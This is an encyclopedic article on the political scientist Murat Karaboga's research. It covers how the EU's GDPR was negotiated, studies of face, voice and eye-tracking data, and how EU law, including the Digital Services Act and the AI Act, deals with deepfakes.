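# Murat Karaboga: research on data protection, deepfakes and AI regulation in Europe

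## Career, institute and collaborators

Murat Karaboga is a political scientist at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research ISI in Karlsruhe, Germany. Karaboga studies how the European Union regulates personal data and AI-generated media, and whether those rules address the harms that prompted them. This research began with the politics of EU data protection and later expanded to face and voice recognition and to deepfakes, which Karaboga and colleagues studied for the European Parliament.

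The subject matters for AI regulation because Europe has no single law on what an AI system may do to a person. Deepfakes show this well. A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it seems authentic and shows people saying or doing what they never said or did. At least three EU laws can apply to one:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions under which companies and authorities may process personal data, which can include a recognisable face or voice. The EU institutions agreed on it at the end of 2015 and adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.
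- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, including how they must handle reports of illegal content.
- The AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines deepfakes and obliges those who use AI to make them to disclose that the content is artificial.

Each of these texts came out of years of bargaining between governments, members of parliament, companies and campaigners. Karaboga started from the political science question of why the texts require what they do, rather than the legal question of what they require.

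### Posts and doctorate

Karaboga took up a research post at Fraunhofer ISI in January 2014, in what was then the Competence Center Emerging Technologies, according to the entry *Karaboga, Murat* in KrimDok, a criminology library catalogue at the University of Tübingen. A later version of the entry adds a doctorate (Dr. phil.) from the social sciences faculty of Goethe University Frankfurt, dated 2021. By then Karaboga had worked at the institute for about seven years. The thesis came out as a book three years later, *Die Entstehung der EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (Karaboga, 2024), which explains how the GDPR came about.

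Sources give different titles for Karaboga's later job. CPDP's *Murat Karaboga*, a speaker biography from an annual conference on computers, privacy and data protection, describes Karaboga as a project manager in the institute's information and communication technologies unit. It also credits Karaboga with leading studies on voice, speech and face recognition and on deepfakes, and mentions a newer project on eye tracking. Fraunhofer ISI's *Staff*, on the institute's own website, gives the title as "Researcher". The two titles are compatible if "project manager" describes Karaboga's role in particular studies and not a rank, which seems the likelier reading.

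### Fraunhofer ISI and technology assessment

The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research. ISI studies innovation, including where new technologies come from, how they spread and how they affect society. According to WiHo-Forschung, a German portal for research on science and higher education, it provides analysis and recommendations for action to clients in politics, industry and science. By its own account, Fraunhofer ISI had seven competence centers with a total of 28 business units and aimed to be an independent adviser to society, politics and business. Karaboga's department, Emerging Technologies, also has units for health, industrial technologies and the bioeconomy, and a coordinator for technology assessment.

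Technology assessment is research on the likely effects of a technology and on the policy options for dealing with them. It normally begins when a parliament, ministry or public foundation has to decide whether to act on a technology and commissions a team to work out what is at stake. Two such clients relevant to Karaboga's work are the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) and the Swiss Foundation for Technology Assessment (TA-SWISS).

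The team first narrows the question, since "deepfakes" or "face recognition" is too broad to study. It then describes what the technology can do now and what it may soon do. The researchers gather evidence on its effects from existing studies, interviews with experts and sometimes their own survey or experiment. Lawyers on the team or outside it work out which rules already apply. Where the team finds a harm that existing rules don't cover, or a rule that nobody enforces, it draws up options for the client to choose from, such as a new duty for platforms, money for victim support, or leaving things as they are. A useful option also specifies which body would have to act and what the costs and risks would be.

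Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but have little evidence of what it does. By the time the evidence is good, companies and users have formed habits that are hard to change. This problem is severe for any assessment of AI, and it is a reason to check older findings against later events.

Researchers doing a technology assessment are supposed to start with an open question and report findings that their client may not like, while an advocacy group starts with an aim and looks for the arguments and allies to reach it. The difference is smaller in practice, because researchers who make recommendations have to decide which harms matter most. Fraunhofer ISI describes itself as independent, but public clients choose the questions. Readers can check whether a report includes the evidence and the options the researchers rejected.

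*Akteure, Interessenlagen und Regulierungspraxis im Datenschutz* (Schütz and Karaboga 2015), written with Philip Schütz, a colleague at ISI, illustrates the difference from legal scholarship. Its subtitle describes it as an overview of data protection "from a political science perspective". It is background research and not a technology assessment, but it takes the same approach. It covers the bodies that make and interpret the rules (governments, parliaments, courts, parties and data protection authorities) and the interests that influence them. Following the political scientist Andreas Busch, it groups these interests into economic, security and civil rights interests.

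Schütz and Karaboga discuss Safe Harbor, the agreement under which US companies could handle Europeans' data if they committed to certain principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, in a case that the activist Max Schrems had started. Schütz and Karaboga are as interested in the pressure around the agreement as in the legal question of whether it protected people well enough to be valid. Critics had complained for years that it had little effect, the European Parliament had called for its suspension, and the Commission had been negotiating a replacement with the United States since autumn 2013 without getting one.

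They also noticed that although data protection had plenty of laws and authorities, it was unclear which ministry or parliamentary committee was in charge of it. They therefore declined to call it a policy field and treated it as a topic that cuts across domestic, foreign and economic policy. The subtitle of the 735-page book Karaboga published nine years later does use the term "policy field" (*Politikfeld*). Either Karaboga changed position, or data protection had become a policy field in the meantime.

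### Forum Privatheit

The 2015 paper appeared in a series of the Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy and self-determination in the digital world. The network started in 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence, with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. It combined research in technology, law, economics, the humanities and the social sciences. Seven research institutions took part, with Fraunhofer ISI as coordinator, according to a Forum Privatheit press release (2020).

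In 2021 a larger body, the Plattform Privatheit, took over. Forum Privatheit (2021) announced that the ministry would fund the Forum as part of the new platform from 1 April of that year. The platform links many research projects, and ISI coordinates it with a group of technology lawyers at the University of Kassel. The university's project page, *Scientific Coordination and Moderation of the “Platform Privacy” (PlattformPrivat)*, dates the coordination project from April 2021 to December 2025.

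Michael Friedewald of ISI coordinated the network, and the law professor Alexander Roßnagel is the platform's speaker. Karaboga contributed mainly as an author. The entry *Murat Karaboga* in the library database EconBiz lists eight publications in the Forum's series, six in German and two in English. The first dates from 2014, Karaboga's first year at the institute, and four are from 2018.

Karaboga next helped organise conferences. Friedewald (2023) thanks Karaboga among the people who prepared the network conference behind the volume *Daten-Fairness in einer globalisierten Welt*. Karaboga was also one of the organisers of the October 2023 conference and one of the five editors of the resulting volume, *Data Sharing* (Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues, 2024). *Datenschutz- und Digitalpolitik in krisenhaften Zeiten* (Karaboga, Schmied and colleagues), published in a German journal for technology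 assessment, reports on the platform's tenth annual conference, held in Berlin in October 2025, and has Karaboga as first author. It opens by remarking that the direction of EU policy had long seemed clear, with Germany and the EU going ahead with regulation to protect citizens and European values while also promoting digital innovation.

The stated purpose of the ministry's funding line is to help citizens exercise their right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to decide what happens to one's own data. Researchers who join the network disagree about many things, but they largely take for granted that privacy deserves protection, so their output is not neutral technology assessment.

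### Collaborators and edited books

Karaboga's most frequent collaborator is Friedewald, who is described as an innovation researcher and heads the ISI unit in which Karaboga works. The two have edited several books together. Frank Ebbers and Greta Runge, both also from ISI, helped to prepare the same conferences as Karaboga. Ebbers also co-wrote *Emotions- und Krankheitserkennung mittels biometrischer Verfahren* (Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2023), an article about systems that try to recognise emotions and illnesses from people's bodies. Its second author, Nula Frei, is a lawyer, and a study of face or voice recognition needs someone who can say what the law already forbids.

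The co-editors at Kassel are lawyers too. Roßnagel is a senior professor of public law specialising in technology and environmental law, and was also Hesse's data protection commissioner when the 2025 volume appeared. Christian Geminn teaches public law and the law of the digital society, and manages the Kassel group that coordinates the platform with ISI. Karaboga has edited several conference volumes for Nomos with these two and Friedewald. Stephan Schindler also co-edited the 2024 volume. The latest volume, on data protection and digital policy in times of crisis, came out in 2026. It is listed on the University of Tübingen staff page of Maria Pawelec, who contributed a chapter.

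In the introduction to the 2024 volume, Friedewald and colleagues challenge the popular demand that everyone should share more data. They accept that data can serve research, health care and better public decisions, but think a duty to share is justifiable only if the data directly or indirectly serve the common good. They suggest that the question of what a company owes society becomes more pressing the more people have contributed to its data, the more useful the data are to the public and the more power the company draws from them. EU law does not go that far. They point out that the Data Governance Act of 2022 makes sharing easier for public bodies without requiring it. The Data Act of 2023 gives users of connected devices a right to share data, so a car owner, for instance, can pass the car's data to an insurer or a repair shop.

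Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025) are more combative in *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen*, arguing that search engines, social networks and similar services have become infrastructure, much like roads or power lines. These services need personal data to function and cannot adjust their processing to each user's wishes. Consent therefore becomes a choice between accepting and refusing digital life as a whole, and many people cannot realistically refuse.

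On this basis, they argue that the GDPR misses the overall effect of a large infrastructure on people's freedom, because it applies to those responsible for processing data and covers each processing operation separately. They make a similar criticism of the AI Act, which in their view deals mainly with AI systems as individual products. They still call the EU's rules sensible first steps, but leave open whether these will be enough.

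The argument is convincing on the GDPR but goes a little too far on the AI Act, because that law also has a chapter on general-purpose models. These include the large language models described in the introduction itself as the newest infrastructure. It is hard to tell how much of this is Karaboga's own view, since the 2025 introduction has four authors and the 2024 one has five, and Karaboga is not the first author of either.

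## How EU data protection law was made, and later work on voice, face and eye data

Karaboga wrote the doctoral thesis alone, so it is a better guide to Karaboga's own thinking than the edited volumes. In it, Karaboga tries to explain why the GDPR gave personal data a level of protection that Karaboga calls unprecedented, even though industry and some EU governments resisted strict data protection rules.

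Karaboga (2018), in *The emergence and analysis of European data protection regulation*, called the politics of data protection a "poorly theorized and scarcely researched field". The chapter reviews the existing explanations, describes the stages of European policy and suggests where new research could start.

### The theory and the method

The thesis uses the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the American political scientist Paul Sabatier began to develop in the 1980s. The framework explains policy change as the result of competition between groups whose members share beliefs and coordinate their actions. These groups compete within a "policy subsystem", which consists of the officials, politicians, lobbyists, campaigners and researchers who regularly try to influence policy on one subject.

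These people hardly ever change their general values, such as how to weigh freedom against security. Their beliefs about the subject as a whole, such as whether the state should restrict what companies do with personal data, are nearly as stable. Their opinions about details, such as the size of a fine, change more easily, so opponents can bargain over them. Actors form an advocacy coalition when they share beliefs about the subject as a whole and also coordinate their actions.

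In the framework's original version, policy can change in two ways. Actors may learn from experience and new evidence, which usually changes the details of policy over a decade or so. Or an event outside the subsystem, such as an election or a scandal, may give one coalition new resources, such as public support or allies in office. Major change normally requires such an event. Karaboga also uses two paths to policy change, and discusses the framework's weaknesses and whether it suits decision-making in the EU.

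The thesis covers a single case, the negotiation of the GDPR from the first preparatory consultations in 2009 to the agreement at the end of 2015. Studying one case lets a researcher follow a negotiation closely enough to see who changed position and when. But Karaboga concludes that "numerous factors" worked together, and it is hard to tell which of them were necessary without a second negotiation to compare, such as one with no surveillance scandal partway through.

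To find the coalitions, Karaboga identifies the actors in the subsystem, chooses issues they could take a position on, and codes their beliefs. A statistical technique called cluster analysis then groups actors whose coded beliefs are similar. Suppose three trade associations reject strict consent rules and large fines, while two privacy groups want both. The analysis will put the trade associations in one cluster and the privacy groups in another, without the researcher having to decide beforehand who belongs where.

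The result still depends on the choice of items. Similar opinions also don't prove cooperation, since two trade associations can want the same thing without talking to each other. Karaboga therefore combines the analysis of actors in each phase with an account of the events. The method chapter also reflects on norms and objectivity, which is welcome from a researcher whose network largely takes the value of privacy for granted.

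### Advocates of data protection and advocates of flexibility

Karaboga calls the two coalitions the advocates of data protection, who wanted strong protection for individuals, and the advocates of flexibility, who wanted more freedom for those who process data. Privacy organisations, which Karaboga lists in an appendix, are the clearest members of the data protection side. Industry and some member states resisted the high level of protection.

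Their disagreement goes back to the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. According to Schütz and Karaboga, the Commission wanted European rules mainly for economic reasons, because differing national laws threatened to become trade barriers for companies that exchanged personal data. The directive's full title gave equal rank to protecting individuals and to the free movement of data, so each side could claim to be defending one of the law's original purposes.

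Karaboga's thesis spends about 260 pages on the decades before the GDPR negotiations. This history shows that the advocates of data protection had been losing before they succeeded in those negotiations, which an account starting in 2012 would leave out. In Karaboga's account, data protection went through a crisis of legitimacy after 2000, as companies had found ways to make money from personal data and governments wanted more of it after the terrorist attacks between 2001 and 2005. The EU passed a directive on the retention of telecommunications data in 2006 and negotiated over the use of air passengers' data for security purposes.

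According to Karaboga, a growing number of data scandals, shifts in public opinion and German protests against data retention then helped the advocates. Individual politicians and officials in the Parliament and the Commission also took up the subject.

The largest legal change came with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009, which made the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binding. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data as a right separate from the right to private life in Article 7. The treaty also gave the EU an explicit power to legislate on data protection, so the Commission no longer had to present such a law as an internal market measure. In the framework's terms, Karaboga treats the Charter and the treaty as changes to the basic constitutional structure within which the coalitions compete. They made it harder to argue that data protection was just a cost of doing business, though they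 left open what a new law would require. In Karaboga's account, the reform formally began with the Stockholm Programme, the EU's plan for justice and home affairs, which followed soon after the treaty.

### Three phases, 2009 to 2015

Karaboga divides the making of the GDPR into three phases and runs a new cluster analysis for each.

| Phase | Groups Karaboga distinguishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
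| Orientation, 2009–2010 | A data protection community and a flexibility community | The Commission's overall strategy, November 2010 |
| Drafting, 2010–2012 | Two coalitions, and a group of actors willing to compromise | The Commission's draft, January 2012 |
| Conflict, 2012–2015 | Advocates of data protection, advocates of flexibility, and "conditional" advocates of data protection | Agreement on the GDPR, end of 2015 |

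The framework uses "coalition" only for actors who coordinate, so the change from "community" to "coalition" implies that people who had merely agreed with each other began to act together once a law was in sight. The extra groups also matter because conditional supporters, unlike the two opposing camps, can be won over and can therefore decide the outcome.

During the orientation phase, the Commission held a public consultation from 9 July to 31 December 2009 (Fercher and Riedl 2016, *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*). Business groups dominated the consultations before the draft law, but the Commission chose an approach closer to what civil society wanted. So the number of submissions is a poor measure of influence, at least at this stage.

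Lobbyists then turned to the draft, and the Commission's package came late. According to Schütz and Karaboga, Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner responsible, complained that she had never experienced such aggressive lobbying in twenty years of EU politics. Karaboga sorts the contents of the resulting draft into points on which everyone agreed, positions that neither coalition had taken, demands of the flexibility side that the Commission met, and demands of the data protection side that it met. His thesis has about ten pages on the data protection side's successes and about three on the flexibility side's. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the general picture of a draft that favoured data protection.

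The conflict phase began when the draft reached the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments negotiate. Members of the Parliament faced more than 4,000 proposed amendments. Schütz and Karaboga report that many members of the responsible committee had apparently copied whole passages from industry position papers into their amendments. Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the law through that committee, objected to how much influence business lobbyists had. Negotiations stalled in both institutions.

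Newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures on 6 June 2013. That autumn the committee agreed on a compromise, and the full Parliament adopted it by an overwhelming majority on 12 March 2014. In Karaboga's account, the disclosures and the inquiry into them were central to how the Parliament got past its deadlock. Schütz and Karaboga had also mentioned that the Parliament hurried partly because many members wanted to show progress before the European elections in spring 2014.

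The governments took much longer, and the Council reached a common position only on 15 June 2015, after British and German resistance had repeatedly delayed it. Nine days later the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began three-way talks, known as a trilogue, according to *Eine große Chance für Europa* (2015), an opinion by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDSB). The three institutions reached a deal by the end of the year.

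### Rival explanations

Rossi (2018) offers a simpler explanation in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*. Corporations were shaping Europe's privacy rules until Snowden's disclosures made internet privacy a wide public concern. The corporations then lost power, and privacy advocates got their preferences into the law.

Rossi's explanation fits the Parliament well, since its members were very open to business interests before June 2013 and much less so afterwards. It doesn't explain the Commission's draft well, which was already 17 months old when the first Snowden articles appeared. The EU's existing data protection institutions had by then strengthened the advocates' position inside the Commission, and Snowden's leaks can't be the reason there was a strict draft to save. The explanation doesn't fit the Council easily either, since the governments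 needed another two years. Karaboga's longer account covers all of this better, but its "numerous factors" make it harder to prove wrong than Rossi's.

The doctoral thesis *EU politics and the making of the General Data Protection Regulation* puts more weight on institutions than Karaboga does, treating them as the decisive factor, sometimes in combination with other actors. This is compatible with the importance Karaboga gives to the Lisbon Treaty. The two theses differ more in how they describe the result. According to the institutional account, the GDPR strengthened users' rights, but less than originally planned. Karaboga finds an unprecedented level of protection compared with earlier data protection law. Both can be right, because a law can be weaker than its first draft and still stronger than anything before it. Comparing the final text with the draft better shows how much the lobbying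 achieved, and on that comparison the flexibility side did not lose entirely.

*The Road to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation* (Muñiz Hernández, 2025) reconstructs the policy process with a different theory, the Multiple Streams Framework, which goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon. In it, problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely independently of each other. Occasionally a window of opportunity opens, and a determined person can push through a prepared solution before it closes.

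The coalition framework emphasizes lasting beliefs and the streams framework emphasizes timing, but for the GDPR the two overlap a good deal. Snowden's disclosures gave the reform an opportunity, but the draft was ready in time only because people had been working on it for years. Karaboga even uses the streams framework's concept of the policy entrepreneur to describe individuals in the Parliament and the Commission. The frameworks would imply different answers to whether the advocates would have won a year or two later with the same allies and no scandal, which this single case leaves open. Karaboga's 2018 complaint that political scientists ignored the subject clearly no longer holds for the GDPR.

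### Reform proposals and Karaboga's own criticism

The agreement of 2015 is now under revision. ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz-Ticker Juni 2025* (2025) reported that the Council and the Parliament agreed in June 2025 on a separate law to speed up the handling of complaints that involve several countries. That law concerns cooperation between national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, goes further. Among other things, it would adjust the definition of personal data and make it easier to justify using such data to develop AI.

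The reform process was still running in June 2026. *Reformimpulse zur Stärkung von Wettbewerb und Innovation im Kontext Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a paper for Munich's chamber of commerce (IHK München), presents the reform as a chance to remove legal uncertainty for companies that develop or use AI, and includes the GDPR among the laws to reconsider. That same month, in *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes*, Germany's state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) unanimously accepted that the law and its supervision need modernising. They want authorities to cooperate more closely but supervision to stay local. The old dispute between protection and flexibility has returned, with AI now the main argument for flexibility.

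In *Datenschutzrechtliche Gestaltungsmöglichkeiten jenseits der Ermächtigung des Individuums*, Karaboga makes a different criticism of the GDPR. The regulation tries to protect people by empowering them as individuals to consent, object, or ask a company what data it holds about them. It is doubtful whether this is enough as digital systems become more complex, and few people have the time to check what dozens of companies do with their data. There was a similar debate about consumer and environmental protection, where people are not, for example, expected to test their own tap water.

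Karaboga proposes a multi-stakeholder impact assessment, which would involve more of the parties with a stake in the outcome. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess the risks before they process data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, but it leaves the assessment largely to them. Involving more parties could uncover harms that a company has no reason to look for. It could also become a formality if the company picks the participants, so its value depends heavily on who chooses them and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

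### Voice, speech and face recognition

Individual control is especially weak when a system recognises people by their bodies. Karaboga led a study of such systems for TA-SWISS between August 2020 and October 2022. The resulting book, *Automatisierte Erkennung von Stimme, Sprache und Gesicht* (Karaboga, Frei and colleagues, 2022), covers technical, legal and social questions. Karaboga is the first of its six authors. TA-SWISS's project page, *Speech, speaker and facial recognition*, lists Friedewald first in the project group, followed by Karaboga and Astrid Epiney, a law professor at the University of Fribourg.

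Karaboga and colleagues start from existing uses. A smart speaker recognises spoken words and plays the music its owner asks for. A bank can check a caller's identity by voice. Police can search video footage for a suspect's face.

The risk of error differs greatly between these uses. A phone that unlocks by face compares one face with one stored record, whereas a police search may compare one face with thousands of records. A system that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 would rarely cause problems for a phone's owner, but a police search through 100,000 faces would produce about ten false matches, any of whom may be innocent.

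Some systems do more than identify people. EPTA's *Voice, speech and face recognition*, a project entry from the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, says the technology can make everyday life safer and easier, for instance at border crossings. It also warns that biometric data could conceivably be used to infer a person's emotional state, personality or health. Such inferences can do harm whether or not they are correct. For example, an employer may reject an applicant because of a false reading of their mood, and the applicant will probably never find out why.

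In a short profile of the study, TA-SWISS (2022) stresses that a person's face and voice are unique and can't be changed. If biometric data are stolen, they can't be replaced like a password. The study therefore emphasises that they need special protection as particularly sensitive personal data. Among other things, it recommends making it easy for users to delete their data, and it favours processing data on the device instead of in the manufacturer's cloud. A smart speaker, for example, could then understand a command without sending the recording anywhere.

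These two measures are practical and suit people who own the device. They do little for someone who walks past a camera, because that person has no account to delete data from and may not know that the camera recognises faces. Processing data on the device also doesn't stop the device from drawing conclusions about its user. In such cases, a rule about permitted uses is more effective than a privacy setting. The EU has since adopted such a rule. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't apply in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

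Karaboga, Ebbers and colleagues also worried that, with so many applications spreading at once, critics would each concentrate on a few aspects and lose sight of the rest. At a summer school in 2022, they held a workshop to develop critiques of three areas of application and collect first ideas for categories that would fit several of them. Such categories could help legislators avoid regulating each technology separately.

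### Eye tracking and PRETINA

Karaboga's next biometric subject was eye tracking, which uses cameras to work out where someone is looking. Gressel, Overdorf and colleagues, including Karaboga (2023), describe the ethical, technical and legal sides of privacy in eye tracking and insist that privacy is much more than data protection. They recommend ways to reduce the risks and discuss cases where the risks outweigh the benefits.

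Kröger, Lutz and Müller, who were not part of this team, reviewed the research and found that eye-tracking data may contain information about a person's age, drug use, emotional state, fears and sexual preferences, and that doctors can use certain measures to diagnose illnesses. Researchers often made these inferences under controlled conditions, and a consumer headset won't necessarily allow the same ones. Still, people have little conscious control over their eye movements, so they cannot easily keep such information private.

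PRETINA, a project on privacy-preserving and legally compliant eye tracking, runs from August 2024 to July 2027. Germany's research ministry funds it with €1.83 million, according to the University of Kassel's *Privacy-preserving and legally compliant eye tracking in everyday digital life (PRETINA)*. Fraunhofer ISI coordinates the project and studies the social and economic effects. Researchers in Tübingen work on the ethics, and researchers in Kassel work on the law. The other partners are the University of Stuttgart and the company Blickshift. The partners plan to write guidelines that help companies make money from eye tracking while protecting privacy. The project had a panel at the 2026 CPDP conference in Brussels.

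The team is looking at headsets for computer games and, according to the University of Tübingen, plans to run studies and talk to players at a games fair. One question is how the free decision to buy a headset relates to consent to eye tracking. A headset may track the eyes to save computing power by drawing the picture sharply only where the player is looking. An advertiser could use the same measurements to learn which objects in the game held the player's attention. Buying the headset may reasonably imply agreement to the first use, but hardly to the second.

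## Deepfakes in EU law: the 2021 Parliament study and Karaboga's own analysis

Karaboga's work on deepfakes began with a study commissioned by the European Parliament. The Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, published *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021) in July 2021. Its findings are the joint work of seven authors: Karaboga at Fraunhofer ISI, three researchers at the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, two at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and one at the Technology Centre in Prague.

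The Commission had proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, and members of the Parliament needed to know whether these drafts would deal with deepfakes. Karaboga then took up the same question alone in a German book chapter, where he draws on the study and adds some judgements of his own.

### The study for the Parliament

The team searched scientific databases for articles from 2019 to 2021 and collected 35 reports by organisations such as Europol, NATO and Mozilla. They looked through online forums where people share deepfakes and the software for making them. They also analysed the relevant EU laws and policy programmes and interviewed nine experts. They then drafted policy options and asked three reviewers to criticise them.

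This is a good way to map a new subject quickly, but it produces no new figures on how many people deepfakes harm or how often viewers believe them. The team's view of the risks therefore depends heavily on other people's estimates.

Van Huijstee and colleagues divide the possible harms into psychological (such as bullying and extortion), financial (such as fraud and identity theft) and societal (such as damage to elections, courts and the news media). One deepfake can cause several of these in turn. It usually first harms the person it shows, then a group or organisation, and eventually perhaps society. For example, an innocent defendant may lose a case because of a forged recording. This then damages the court's reputation, and if it happens often enough, judges may stop trusting genuine recordings too.

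In 2021 the societal harms of deepfakes were mostly predictions, but the technology was already harming individuals, since people mainly used it to put women's faces into pornographic videos.

The team identified five points at which policymakers can intervene. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) lists the options for each in a briefing with the same title as the study. They include:

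- Technology: oblige companies that offer deepfake tools to build in labels, or classify the tools as high-risk, which would require risk assessments and human oversight.
- Creation: ban certain uses, such as pornography without consent, and limit the exceptions to the duty to label.
- Circulation: make platforms run detection software, remove a deepfake when its victim reports it, or slow its spread by limiting how users can share it.
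- Target: set up national advice centres that help victims to get content removed, identify the perpetrator and find psychological support.
- Audience: pay for media literacy and good journalism, and build systems that let viewers check whether a video is authentic.

The briefing mentions several drawbacks of the options. Restricting access to detection software would make it harder for forgers to learn how to evade it, but could also exclude people with a legitimate use for it. Bans should take account of freedom of expression, and independent oversight could limit the power of platforms to decide alone what is harmful. The briefing is less cautious about slowing the spread of deepfakes, stating that "freedom of speech is a fundamental right, freedom of reach is not". This is too simple, because a rule that keeps a video from most of its audience restricts the person who posted it and so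 also needs a justification.

Van Huijstee and colleagues concluded that regulating AI would not be enough, because film-makers can produce videos similar to deepfakes with 3D animation, and because deepfakes need platforms or broadcasters to reach the public. Deepfakes are also hard to define in law, since whether a video seems authentic depends on who is watching and what they already know. The team expected that people would have to become more distrustful of all recordings. But that distrust also makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

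### Karaboga's account of a patchwork

In *Die Regulierung von Deepfakes auf EU-Ebene*, Karaboga (2023) calls the EU's rules on deepfakes a patchwork (*Flickenteppich*). The chapter treats the DSA and the AI Act as Commission proposals, although the EU had adopted the DSA by the time the book came out. Karaboga takes many of the chapter's policy proposals from the STOA study, so they don't independently support it.

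Karaboga concludes that hate speech was a bigger part of the deepfake problem at the time than disinformation. Most of the literature treated deepfakes as a form of disinformation and focused on the risks to elections and public trust. Karaboga cites an estimate that pornography made up over 90% of harmful deepfakes in 2019 and showed almost only women. Most of it stayed on specialised websites, but people increasingly used such videos elsewhere to defame, threaten or blackmail women.

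The EU had no law specifically on deepfakes, unlike some US states. California and Texas had banned manipulated material about political candidates in the period before an election, and Virginia had made it a crime to spread manipulated material in order to defame, intimidate or blackmail someone. China required deepfakes to be labelled and wanted platform users to register with their ID or phone number. Karaboga rejects China's far-reaching surveillance as incompatible with European values. But the STOA team did not rule out a milder version, in which users would have to identify themselves only before uploading certain kinds of content.

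Karaboga thinks existing EU rules, together with national laws against defamation and intimidation, already had a similar effect to the American laws. Under the GDPR, someone who makes a deepfake of an ordinary person usually needs that person's consent, while satire about a public figure may be lawful without it. The person shown can object and demand deletion, but these rights are of little use if nobody can identify the maker or if the maker lives in another country.

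Copyright law can also help, since many deepfakes reuse film scenes or photographs. But it has exceptions for parody, and it protects the owner of the footage, who is often not the person in the deepfake. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires video platforms to protect minors and act against hate speech, for instance with age checks or filters. Karaboga thinks the directive could help contain pornographic deepfakes. Separate EU laws cover child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The EU had relied since 2018 on voluntary commitments by platforms to counter disinformation and was only starting to make them more binding.

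#### The DSA proposal

Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a platform had to delete illegal content once it knew about it. The directive did not settle what counted as knowing, so a platform could argue that a user's complaint wasn't enough and wait for a court order. Users whose lawful posts were deleted could challenge the decision in only some member states.

The DSA proposal kept the basic rule but added a common procedure for reporting illegal content. It also let users contest removals and required platforms to document their reasons. It left the definition of illegal content to other laws. Karaboga expected the common procedure to make it easier to get unlawful deepfakes deleted.

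Karaboga thought the main danger was that platforms would delete too much. The proposal did not require platforms to check uploads against the law, but it let them use automatic filters to enforce their own rules. A platform could therefore write the law into its own rules and filter for violations. If the filter deleted a satirical video of a minister, the video's maker could complain, but Karaboga expected many people not to bother with a long procedure.

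Karaboga nevertheless takes up the STOA study's idea that, if platforms are going to use filters anyway, the EU could oblige them to look for inauthentic videos and accounts, and then to label the videos or blur the faces in them. This is hard to reconcile with the worry about excessive deletion, because detectors make mistakes. Wrongly flagging genuine footage of police violence would discredit the footage, and blurring it could hide the evidence. Labelling is safer because viewers can still see the video and judge for themselves.

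#### The AI Act proposal

The Commission put deepfakes into a low-risk category, for which it mainly proposed transparency duties. Anyone who used an AI system to make a deepfake would have to disclose that the content was artificial, with exceptions for law enforcement, free expression, art and science. But the Commission classed police use of deepfake detection software as high-risk.

Karaboga mainly objects that the duty applied to the users of these systems and not to the companies that make or offer them. This made little difference for ordinary face-swap apps, which already put their logo on the videos. But people who spread a fake to deceive or humiliate someone will not label it, and a company could have lawfully offered them software designed to add no label. Karaboga wants the duty to cover makers and providers too, but admits that some would probably move their services outside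 the EU.

It was also unclear how the authorities would recognise an unlabelled deepfake. Karaboga thought the law should regulate the spread of detection software, since this could slow criminals. Other recommendations fall outside both laws: member states should support victims, the EU should fund research on detection, and there should be a Europe-wide effort to inform people about the dangers.

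Karaboga doubted that the final laws would curb the feared dangers, and doubted even more that they would be useful, because much of the research on the effects of deepfakes rested on assumptions. This caution is sensible for elections and public trust, but less so for pornographic deepfakes, whose victims Karaboga had already described.

### The AI Act's labelling rules in December 2026

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. The STOA definition covers only people, but the Act can also cover a fake video of a burning power station. Karaboga had suggested that the definition might have to include things such as invented natural disasters, but the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already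 covered more than people.

Article 50 now places duties on both the providers of AI systems and the "deployers" who use them. Providers must add marks that software can read, and deployers must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, according to *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, a Commission notice reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

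The duty for providers closes much of the gap that Karaboga criticised. Under the Act's rules on scope, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. But viewers learn nothing from a machine-readable mark unless a platform or app reads it and shows them the result. People who want to deceive can still use software that adds no mark, or try to remove a mark that has been added.

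The duty for deployers has gaps too. The Act does not treat people as deployers if they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes an unlabelled video for friends is probably exempt, and someone who makes one to humiliate a former partner may try to claim the same exemption.

The exceptions have become narrower. The Commission had wanted to exempt deepfakes when necessary for free expression, and the STOA team warned that a broad reading of this exemption would leave many of them unlabelled. Under the final text, the makers of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work" must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A film could perhaps disclose it in the credits. Only uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are fully exempt. The word "evidently" is a risk for satirists, because the lighter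 duty depends on whether an authority recognises the work as satire.

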